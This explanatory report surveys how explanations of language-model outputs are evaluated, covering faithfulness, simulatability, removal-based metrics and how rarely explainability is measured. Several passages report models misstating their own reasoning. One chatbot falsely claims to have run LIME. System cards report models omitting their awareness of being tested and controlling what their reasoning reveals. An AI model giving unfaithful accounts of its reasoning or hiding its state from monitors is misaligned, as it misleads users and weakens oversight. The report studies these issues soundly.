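# How the Quality of Language Models' Explanations Is Measured, and Why It Is Measured Less Than Other Qualities

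## What would make an explanation of a language model's answer a good one?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. A model works one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, does arithmetic on them through many layers, and ends with a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers in the middle are usually called activations, as in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a research tool. Activations carry no labels, and if a model answers that a patient probably has heart disease because he is old, that reason isn't written in the model's code.

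An explanation is any account, in words or as marked text, of why a model gave an output. People want explanations mostly when a test score isn't enough to decide whether to rely on a system. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace this need to incompleteness. They argue that people want to see a system's reasons because nobody can list every situation in which a medical system might fail, or fully define what it means for a lender to be fair. They see no such need where mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that a system works, such as with machines that sort mail by postal code.

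The study of explanations is called both explainability and interpretability, and writers disagree over whether the two words mean the same thing. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a model interpretable only if a person can directly understand its computations, and she regards after-the-fact explanations as approximations that may mislead. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes her distinction but does not use it. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) treats the words as synonyms. This report also uses both words to mean the effort to make a model's workings understandable to people.

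### Four kinds of explanation

Hong and Roth (2026) observe in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* that the word "explanation" covers things with little in common. A highlighted word and a fluent paragraph differ in where they come from and in what a reader can do with them. An invented case helps distinguish these kinds of explanation. A doctor gives a model a short record: male, 71 years old, chest pain, normal blood pressure, normal cholesterol. The model answers that the man probably has heart disease. Suppose the answer depended only on age. Changing 71 to 35 would then change the answer to "unlikely", while deleting the chest pain would have no effect.

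A highlight explanation, also called a feature attribution, gives each word of the input a score for how much it mattered to the output. One way to get the scores is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several others. An accurate highlight of the patient's record would put nearly all the weight on "71". Sun also notes that scoring words separately can't show the effects of combinations. If chest pain counted only in patients over 60, the separate scores for "chest pain" and the patient's age wouldn't reveal that rule.

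A self-explanation is the model's own plain-language account of its answer. When the doctor asks why, the model replies that chest pain is a classic symptom of heart disease. It produces that sentence like any other text, by computing likely next tokens. Nothing in this process forces the sentence to match the computation behind the diagnosis, and in this case it doesn't.

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. According to Sun, researchers introduced it mainly to make models better at reasoning, so its use as an explanation is something of a by-product. The steps become part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so they can influence that answer, unlike a sentence added afterwards. But that text also includes the patient's record, so a model could write three sensible steps about chest pain and then draw its answer directly from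 the patient's age.

Researchers can also pick out a part inside the model, such as a single neuron, and describe what makes it active. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examines several neurons, including one that responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm" and another that responds to loud noises. Since a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, many researchers first apply a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many parts, each meant to stand for one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls the description of such a part a hypothesis. Suppose a researcher finds a part that becomes active on the patient's record, gathers other passages that activate it, sees medical notes full of chest pain, and labels the part "chest pain". If the people in those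 notes were also old, the label may be wrong, because the part may respond to old age instead. Testing the part on notes about young people with chest pain would expose the mistake.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

The model's remark about chest pain would satisfy most readers, but it is false as an account of what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) used terms from earlier work to draw the distinction the field still uses, between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The chest-pain explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the same combination in court, where a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along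 with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest this may be the worst case. A judge given an obviously bad explanation would at least know to be wary of it.

An explanation can be factually correct and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer, and checking its facts won't reveal the error. Chest pain is a symptom of heart disease, so a cardiologist who compares the explanation with a textbook will find nothing wrong. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) uses a separate word, truthfulness, for agreement with external facts or with the source text.

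A faithful explanation can also sound bad. "Because he is 71" is a poor reason to diagnose heart disease in a man with normal blood pressure and cholesterol, but a doctor would want to know that the model relied on it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated rule is to refuse every request that contains the word "bomb" and no others. An accurate statement of this rule is valuable even though the rule is bad, because a reader can tell which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will allow. Grading an explanation is therefore different from grading the reasoning it reports, and a reader who prefers the explanation with the better reasoning will sometimes prefer the false one.

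An explanation can be more or less faithful to the model's computation. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of that computation, so a critic can always find an input on which the explanation doesn't match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg think searching for such counterexamples has become unproductive, and they call for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

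Utility is how much an explanation helps a person do a task, such as spotting the model's errors. It doesn't follow from faithfulness, and it isn't good evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though every explanation misstates what the model relied on. A complete printout of the model's activations would be as faithful as an explanation could be, but no doctor could use it.

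### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks for measuring it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to find a change to the input that would alter it. Hase and Bansal changed the second task by supplying the altered input, called a counterfactual, and asking people to predict the model's output for it. This version is much easier to run on many cases, and Hong and Roth also use it.

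The score is usually how much more accurately readers predict the model's answers with the explanation than without it. If they predict 70 answers out of 100 correctly without the explanation and 78 with it, the score is 8 points. The baseline is subtracted because a reader who knows some medicine, for example, would guess many of the model's diagnoses anyway.

An explanation can also make readers' predictions worse. Suppose readers are told that the model answered "probably" for the 71-year-old because of his chest pain, and are then asked about a man of 35 who is otherwise identical. They will predict "probably" again, but the model will answer "unlikely". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its test with nearly the same pair of patients. The paper reports results for 18 models, with other language models as the readers. The explanations improved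 predictions overall, but between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led every reader to the wrong prediction.

Researchers disagree about what a simulatability score measures. Mayne and colleagues use it to measure faithfulness, reasoning that an explanation that reveals how a model decides should help people predict its decisions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, distinguish it from faithfulness and treat it as a measure of usefulness. Sun also counts predicting a model's behaviour as a test of utility. *ALMANACS (2023)*, an earlier benchmark, takes a position between these two that I think is hard to improve on.

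A completely faithful explanation that left nothing out would let a reader predict the model's answers, so simulatability is necessary for an explanation to be both faithful and complete. It isn't sufficient, because models are often right, and so anything that teaches the reader the right answers will raise the score. A page from a cardiology textbook would help people predict a competent model's diagnoses, even though it has nothing about the model in it. A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false, since a true explanation can be incomplete. For example, "because he is 71" doesn't help a reader predict the model's answer when the patient's blood pressure changes.

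*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses "simulatability" in an older sense, to mean the transparency of a model as a whole rather than a property of an explanation.

### Who takes part in the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how real their task is.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a level of evaluation application-grounded when the intended users do their actual work. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, and the researcher measures whether the explanations lead to better diagnoses or reveal more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much a human colleague's explanations would have helped. Such studies take time, money and willing experts.

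Human-grounded tests still use people but give them a simpler task. Lay volunteers might read the explanation of the 71-year-old's diagnosis and predict the model's answer for someone else, or they might pick the better of two explanations. These tasks cost less and can draw on far more participants. Picking the better explanation mostly measures plausibility, while predicting the model's answer measures simulatability. Hase and Bansal found an early sign that this difference matters when they tested 32 students on models much simpler than today's. The students' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

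Functionally grounded tests use a formula instead of people to score an explanation. For example, a program might delete "71" from the record, run the model again and measure how much the answer changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such tests chiefly for kinds of model that studies with people have already shown to be understandable, though they also allow them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Many researchers now give the prediction task from human-grounded tests to a language model instead of a volunteer, which raises the separate question of how closely the model's behavior matches a person's.

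Ranking the levels with the doctors at the top is about right for utility, and Singh and colleagues call improvement in a real setting with people the ideal test. The ranking doesn't hold for faithfulness. Cardiologists can't see the computation, so their approval of the chest-pain explanation is no evidence that the model based its answer on chest pain. The case of the highlighted commas shows that better decisions are no evidence either. Researchers may learn more about faithfulness from a crude program that edits the patient's age than from a costly trial in a hospital.

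### The missing answer key

Testing whether a model diagnoses well is simple in outline. A researcher runs the model on the records of past patients whose diagnoses are known and counts the matches. The known diagnoses are the answer key, or ground truth, which is the independently known right answer against which to check a measurement. There is no such answer key for faithfulness. The records show that the man had heart disease, but not why the model answered as it did, and, as Sun points out, nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly to record it.

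Experts can't fill in the column, because they can only mark the words that they would have relied on themselves. Some datasets contain such marks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which annotators highlighted the parts of a text that justified their decisions. But comparing an explanation with those marks measures its plausibility. A cardiologist would mark "chest pain", so the false explanation would get full credit. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation wouldn't need it. They add that a test should work equally well on the model's wrong answers, where a human account of the right answer is irrelevant.

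We know what role age played in the 71-year-old's case only because the case is invented. With a real model, researchers have to infer that role from indirect evidence, and each way of doing so brings its own assumptions, which is one reason no standard metric exists. Anthropic's tool for describing activations in words is one workaround. Because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, Anthropic's researchers train one copy of the model to describe the activation and another to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. They count a description as good if the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Anthropic reports that the descriptions still sometimes mention details that the original text never contained. Anyone can catch those errors by rereading the text, but a wrong claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch because there is no text to check it against.

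## How often is explanation quality measured, compared with accuracy or fairness?

The most direct comparison comes from medicine. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (August 2026), Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues reviewed 247 studies that tested language models on health-care tasks. They sorted the studies' measurements into topics from a Japanese government guideline on AI. Of these studies, 143 (57.9%) measured accuracy, 93 (37.7%) measured fairness and inclusiveness, and 15 (6.1%) measured explainability.

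The studies therefore measured accuracy more than nine times as often as explainability. Medical researchers mostly check whether the model is right, and they tend to skip several other qualities besides explainability. Only 17 studies measured robustness, 11 measured whether a model's statements could be verified, two measured privacy protection and none measured security.

The 6.1% probably overstates how often anyone tested an explanation. Matsuoka and colleagues assigned measurements to topics by keyword, and the keywords for explainability were "readability", "transparency", "visibility", "understandability" and "clarity". If researchers ask a chatbot about knee surgery and run its reply through a readability formula, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, the result fits the keyword "readability". But the formula measures how hard the reply is to read, not why the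 model gave it. Any of the 15 studies could be of this kind, so it may be that none of them tested faithfulness.

The fairness figure has the same weakness. Its keywords include "concise" and "comprehensive" alongside "bias" and "fair", so a study that rated answers for brevity could count as a study of fairness. The six-to-one ratio between fairness and explainability therefore compares two loosely defined categories. Accuracy is more clearly defined, although the article gives 143 studies in one place and 131 in another.

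A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, did the sorting, and no human checked it against an independent reading. Instead, the team used a program to compare each assigned topic with the type of metric, and the two matched for 98.9% of the values. This is good evidence that the sorting was consistent, but it doesn't show whether readability belongs under explainability.

The review may also have left out studies that looked at explanations in other ways. The team searched the literature in January 2025 and kept only studies with a numerical result it could score, which cut the remaining 761 articles to 247. A study that only interviewed doctors about a model's explanations would have been excluded. The count is best read as a record of the numerical results medical researchers had published by the start of 2025.

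The review also gives average scores of 0.69 for explainability and 0.73 for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their closeness is little reassurance, because the explainability score averages 15 studies that measured different things, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.81.

### What general benchmarks score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring a model's answers. Three well-known benchmarks from 2022 to 2024 were designed to measure more than accuracy, and their lists of qualities show what their designers thought was worth testing.

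The earliest, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, uses seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *DecodingTrust* (2023) covers toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three forms of robustness. Neither benchmark scores explanations.

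*TrustLLM* (2024) names eight dimensions of a trustworthy model and provides tests for six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It has no tests for the other two, transparency and accountability. Explanations fit best under transparency, although that dimension also covers what a developer discloses about how it built the model.

So all three benchmarks score fairness and none scores explanations. This contrast is clearer than the medical one because it doesn't depend on how anyone sorted keywords. But three lists of tests can't show how often researchers run those tests, and the lists are old for this field.

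### What developers report when they release a model

AI developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran before release. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that September, Anthropic wrote about the model's chain of thought: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The same card reports results for political bias and for a standard benchmark of social bias.

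Anthropic had run such evaluations before, but according to the card, the best of them relied on subtle kinds of misbehavior that recent models no longer regularly showed. A test of whether a model admits to a certain kind of cheating works only if the model cheats. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's statement as evidence of a gap in evaluation and offer their own prediction test to fill it, since that test doesn't depend on catching a model in a particular failure.

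Instead of running a dedicated test, Anthropic's staff reviewed material from late in the model's training and a limited set of transcripts from automated safety tests. They found no case where the reasoning was clearly misleading about what the model did next, and they expected it to be faithful enough to be useful for safety. This kind of review can catch a model that writes one thing and does another. It is much less likely to catch an explanation that fits the model's action but gives the wrong cause, such as the one that cited chest pain for a diagnosis that depended on age.

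A month later, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* told readers that the model's displayed reasoning had "an uncertain degree of accuracy".

The 2026 cards contain more measurements, but most are not of explanation quality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has a seven-page section on monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and other evidence. One of the section's measurements is how well the model can obey instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than its recent Opus models. The card's table of contents lists no section on reasoning faithfulness.

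The old difficulty also recurs in the June card. Anthropic skipped one group of monitorability tests, in which researchers intervene to change a model's behavior, because earlier interventions had too little effect on recent Claude models to give informative scores.

Some other results in the June card bear on faithfulness, though under different names. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was aware of being tested or of misbehaving, and compared these with what the model wrote. It found that the model did not always mention its awareness of being tested. This is evidence that the written reasoning leaves things out, but it covers only a few chosen topics and doesn't provide a general faithfulness score.

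Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly lists a section in its table of contents on the model's control over its chain of thought, but none on faithfulness. In the summary, Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling its chain of thought, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

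The June card's chapter on capabilities runs to 56 pages, compared with seven on monitorability and about three on political and social bias. By this crude measure, Anthropic gives the model's written reasoning more space than bias, the reverse of the pattern in the medical studies and the benchmarks. But nearly all of that attention goes to the chain of thought, and none of the three full cards lists a section on self-explanations. All of these documents also come from one company, so they can't show what developers in general report.

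### Explanations as a research topic

Low counts in other people's evaluations might matter less if a large body of research were devoted to explanations. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched nearly 250,000 papers dated between 2022 and early 2025, found 14,648 that discuss the limitations of language models, and grouped these by topic using two clustering methods. Reasoning, hallucination (the production of false statements), security and social bias all emerged as topics, but explainability did not emerge under either method.

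The nearest topic, "trustworthiness", combines transparency with the reliability and reproducibility of outputs. It accounts for about 12% of the 2024 papers on language models on the preprint server arXiv, while bias and fairness account for about 4%. These figures don't show how much of the 12% concerns explanations. There may also be papers on explanations even though the topic isn't listed separately. A paper on unfaithful chains of thought could easily be classified under "reasoning", and the collection would leave out a paper that presents a new explanation method without dwelling on any limitation.

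Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on explanations has produced methods faster than it has worked out what the methods are for. They identified 108 of the 1,978 papers accepted at the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, as related to interpretability or explainability. That is about 5%, which makes it a small but active specialty.

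Their main survey covers 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), mostly from 2023 and 2024. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims to do. The table compares those results with the ones for ACL.

| What the paper claims to do | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 66% |
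| Test the faithfulness of explanations | 56% | 55% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% | 20% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 20% |
| Simulate a user study | 4% | 14% |
| Give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% | 4% |

The ACL column is more relevant to language models, because only about a quarter of the papers from the other three conferences demonstrate applications in language, while nearly half demonstrate them in computer vision. Almost the same share of papers in each column claim to test faithfulness. ACL papers are more likely to test with people, and also more likely to use a simulation in place of people.

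The 56% figure and the 6.1% figure for medicine have different denominators. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted papers about explanations, while Matsuoka and colleagues counted evaluations of models for medical use. Researchers who invent an explanation method often test whether it is faithful, but those checking whether a model is fit for a hospital rarely test its explanations. Since most explanation papers propose a new method, people with a method to promote also do much of the testing.

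Even within explanation research, the 56% figure reflects only what papers claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues deliberately didn't ask the language model whether each paper's test was any good, so a careful experiment and a token check both count as a yes. Recording the claims also introduced some error. The team compared 25 of the model's answers with their own and agreed with 88% of them, which is decent overall, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to show how reliable any single row of the table is.

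The figure for formal definitions may be the most informative. If about nine in ten papers don't define their goal, two papers can both report success at "explainability" while measuring different things. As Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, a definition need not be mathematical, so some of those papers may still have a clear goal in plain words.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found a far lower share of studies with people. Of 18,254 papers that matched keywords on explainability and interpretability, 128, or 0.7%, included some form of human study. The gap between 0.7% and 11% has a lot to do with how each team collected its papers. Suh and colleagues began with a very broad set and then searched for terms that suggested human involvement, which could miss studies described in other words. Moshkovitz and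 colleagues kept only conference papers that were mainly about explainability, and left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The true share depends on what counts as an explainability paper, but testing with people is not normal practice by either count.

### What users of explanation methods do

Published papers show what researchers choose to write up. Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method, including how they had checked that the explanations were correct. Respondents could give more than one answer.

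Fifteen of them (44.1%) had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, the most common check, which tests plausibility but not faithfulness. Thirteen had run sanity checks suited to their field, 12 had used a clear quantitative metric, and four had done a user study. Eight (23.5%) had not evaluated correctness at all, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

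When asked about difficulties, 15 people said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. People often chose a method for convenience. Ease of use or good documentation was cited by 18 people, popularity by 16, and rigorous research behind the method by only 10.

With 34 respondents, these percentages are rough. If five more people had known how to check an explanation, the 44% figure would have been 29%. About 70% of the respondents worked in universities, and only eight had used explanations based on language models, so the survey is weak evidence about companies that run chatbots. But the respondents had direct experience of explanation methods, and most had at least three years in machine learning. People with less training are unlikely to find the checking easier.

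Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer, and they cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. An explanation can still help someone who can't check it, for instance by suggesting where to look for a bug.

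## How do researchers test whether highlighted words really mattered?

Researchers usually check a highlight explanation by deleting the highlighted words, running the model again and measuring how much its answer changes. If the model still classifies a film review as positive without the highlighted words, those words probably didn't matter much. A program can run this test on thousands of texts without human ratings.

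### Deleting the highlights, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, drew on earlier work to define two scores that researchers still use. Call the full text x and the highlighted words r, and let m(x) be the probability the model gives to its answer when it reads x. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

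Suppose a model gives the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and I left happy" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An explanation method highlights "superb" and "happy". Without those words, the probability drops to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those words, it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. Good highlights have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is a little confusing, because a score near zero means the words were sufficient.

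The two scores detect different mistakes. If the method had highlighted only "superb", the word "happy" would have kept the probability up after the deletion, and the low comprehensiveness score would have shown that something was missing. If a review calls a film "not bad" and the method highlights only "bad", deleting that word might change the answer a lot. But "bad" on its own would push the model towards "negative", so the sufficiency score would show that the highlight had left out "not".

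A method could get a perfect sufficiency score, and usually a high comprehensiveness score, by highlighting the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal lengths. They either take as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also score random highlights, to show how much deleting words at random affects the model's prediction.

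On film reviews, random highlights scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness. The best method, LIME, scored 0.187. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. Highlights based on attention, the weights that control how much a model draws on each word, scored 0.129. The models tested were much smaller than today's.

### Text that nobody would write

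The main objection to removal tests is that deletion produces text unlike anything in the model's training data, such as "Superb happy" as a film review. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35, the fall may come partly from losing important words and partly from the remaining text being strange. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) adds that a model is unlikely to receive such inputs in real use. Comparing a method's highlights with random ones helps, since deleting random words also produces strange text, but some deletions garble a sentence more than others.

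Researchers can also retrain the model after removing words, so that text with gaps is normal for it. DeYoung and colleagues contrast their scores with ROAR, a 2019 method that deletes a fraction of the input, trains a new model on what is left, and repeats this for each fraction. But the new model may have learned to use clues that the original ignored, and few researchers could afford to retrain a large language model several times to check one set of highlights.

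Soft masking, which Zhao and Aletras introduced in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), addresses the same problem with less computation. It randomly sets some of the numbers that represent a token in the model to zero, instead of deleting the whole token, and the token's highlight score determines what share. For soft comprehensiveness, a token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers and a token with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. For soft sufficiency, the first token keeps about 80% and the second keeps about 10%. Researchers don't have to choose a cut-off, and two methods that pick the same top words but weight them differently no longer get the same result.

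To test whether soft masking was an improvement, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each metric scored a real method's highlights better than random ones. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases, compared with 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%, compared with 34.9% for ordinary sufficiency. The soft versions clearly did better, but chance would give 50%. Either the metrics were poor at detecting good highlights or many of the highlights were no better than random, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

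Researchers adopted soft masking anyway. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) used it instead of ordinary removal in *EvalxNLP*, a software tool for comparing explanation methods, because they considered it more accurate. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports both kinds of score.

### A higher score for keeping more words

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) describes a flaw in soft masking. It examines a version in which a word's highlight score is the probability that the whole word stays in the text. A method that gives higher scores on average therefore keeps more words, and a model that sees more of the original text usually gives an output closer to its original output.

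Huang and Chan demonstrated the effect with film reviews and a version of Meta's Llama model. Random scores kept about 80 words of a review on average, while DeepLIFT, an established method that gives most words very low scores, kept about 20. On this version of soft sufficiency, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132 and DeepLIFT got 0.087. Random scores beat every real method in the comparison except their own, Grad-ELLM, which kept about 62 words; the other six all did worse than random.

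Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, which they call π. They raise all of a method's scores to whatever power makes them average π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 average about 0.26. Their square roots are 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.40, so the right power for a π of 0.40 is one half. The order of the words doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results into one score.

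After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both of the main models, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still had a better average than three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Even the successful methods generally beat random scores only when π was above roughly 0.5, meaning that about half of the text or more was involved. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly. The second possibility would be a problem for users, since readers normally look only at the few brightest words.

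Grad-ELLM had the best average on the corrected comprehensiveness score, but the same team designed both the method and the score. They acknowledge that Grad-ELLM may do less well on tests that depend on the order of a few top words, and that their masking still produces inputs unlike real text. The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it doesn't resolve the original objection. Rankings based on uncorrected soft masking may also need to be rechecked, including the one in which Dhaini and colleagues found DeepLIFT the most faithful method on film reviews.

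### Agreement with people's highlights

Another common test compares the highlighted words with words that people marked, without testing the model itself. In ERASER, a highlighted passage matches a person's passage if more than half of the words marked by the person or the method were marked by both. If a person marks four words and the method marks three of those plus one other, they share three of the five marked words, so the passages match.

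Like the comparison with a cardiologist's marks, this measures plausibility. ERASER's results show how far plausibility can diverge from faithfulness. On film reviews, attention agreed with people better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), although deleting LIME's words changed the model's answers more. The contrast was sharper on reports of medical trials. Attention scored 0.506 for agreement with doctors and no other method scored above 0.016, but deleting attention's words had essentially no effect on the model's confidence. That model was poor at its task, so the medical result is weak evidence on its own.

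Dhaini and colleagues' tool measures agreement with people separately from faithfulness, and a different method scored highest on each. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses agreement with people as one of four measures of how effective an explanation method is. None of the other three is a removal test.

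### Cases where researchers know what the model used

All removal tests infer a word's importance from how much removing it disrupts the model's output. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers know beforehand part of what the highlights should show. They first ask a model a question without any supporting text, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and the model answers "Newport". Then they add a passage that falsely puts the headquarters in Ankara and ask again. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so good highlights should mark the passage and preferably the word "Ankara". If it still answers "Newport", it relied on what it had learned in training.

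They also built cases with an irrelevant passage, with two passages that both contradict the model's memory, and with one of each kind. With two passages, the highlights should show which one supplied the answer. Sun and colleagues ran these four scenarios on four datasets and five models, and compared four highlight methods:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures the change in the model's score for its answer.
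- Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the answer is to each token along the way.
- Attention uses the weights of one influential attention head in the last layer. A head is a component that draws information from other tokens.
- MechLight, their own method, searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, and highlights the tokens that this head draws on.

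MechLight did best overall, but no method did well. In the basic contradiction case, a method's five highest scores in the passage typically reduced the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory by about 20% for feature ablation, 17% for MechLight, and 9% each for integrated gradients and attention.

Removal tests would have given a different impression of attention. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, attention scored best of the four methods on comprehensiveness in the basic case, on both datasets Sun and colleagues checked. On the model Pythia-6.9B, it scored worst. A good removal score is therefore weak evidence that highlights will show where an answer came from.

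Sun and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and attention have no value for showing how a model uses a text, but this is too strong for integrated gradients, which ranked the exact answer word nearly as well as MechLight did. When there was a single contradicting passage, integrated gradients and MechLight both often put that word among their top three.

All four methods got worse as passages grew longer. When there were two long passages, attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one, while the other two methods tended to favour the later one, even after Sun and colleagues swapped the order. The researchers also read 200 cases in which a model had copied its answer from the passage but the top five highlights had missed it. Many of those highlights were on words like "The", on punctuation or on the question itself.

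This is the most convincing kind of test in this area because it has an answer key, but it covers a narrow range of cases. It works only where the passage contradicts the model's memory and the answer is short and comes from one place. The largest model tested had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. MechLight also requires the rival answer as input, which an ordinary user usually wouldn't have.

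### Highlights that models name themselves

Users of a commercial chatbot can't inspect its attention heads, but they can ask it which words mattered. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares such answers with highlights from outside methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B were given pairs of database records from ten datasets and had to decide whether each pair described the same thing, such as a Nikon D850 camera in two shops' catalogues. Along with its decision, each model was asked to score how much the fields or words in the records mattered.

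The outside methods were LEMON, which builds on LIME, and CERTA, which copies values from other records until the model changes its decision. Teofili and colleagues then ran a removal test, deleting between 10% and 90% of the fields or words, starting with those that had the highest scores, and measuring the model's accuracy at each stage. They report the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area is better, because accuracy should drop sharply early on if the deleted words were important.

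The models' own highlights scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while the outside methods stayed below 0.1. The average gap ranged from 0.048 for ChatGPT-5 in one comparison to 0.247 for Llama. LEMON may have had an advantage, since it finds important words by masking or replacing them and the test then deletes them. But CERTA swaps in real values instead and did at least as well, so that advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

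The models' highlights also depended on the prompt. Three styles of prompt often produced quite different rankings for the same pair of records, especially with Claude and Llama. Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had worked out the scores. ChatGPT-5's replies usually stated that it had run LIME, which it hadn't, though several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude's replies described a rule of thumb and stated that it had not run the full LIME procedure. Llama's replies contradicted one another.

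With two of the prompt styles, Claude's highlights scored far worse on pairs it had judged wrongly than on pairs it had judged correctly. That would matter a great deal to someone looking for the cause of an error, but the result is hard to interpret because accuracy on wrong decisions starts at zero. Deleting the words that caused the errors could raise accuracy and make faithful highlights score poorly.

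The outside methods take much more computation, because each altered record requires another run of the model, while a model can name its own highlights in the same reply as its decision. Teofili and colleagues propose a compromise called Ellmer, which uses the model's own highlights to choose which fields or words to alter, then runs an outside method on only those. Ellmer came close to the outside methods in quality. In their analysis, it used ten to a hundred times fewer tokens, although the paper's abstract claims at most about a tenfold saving.

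## How is a model's own account of its decision tested?

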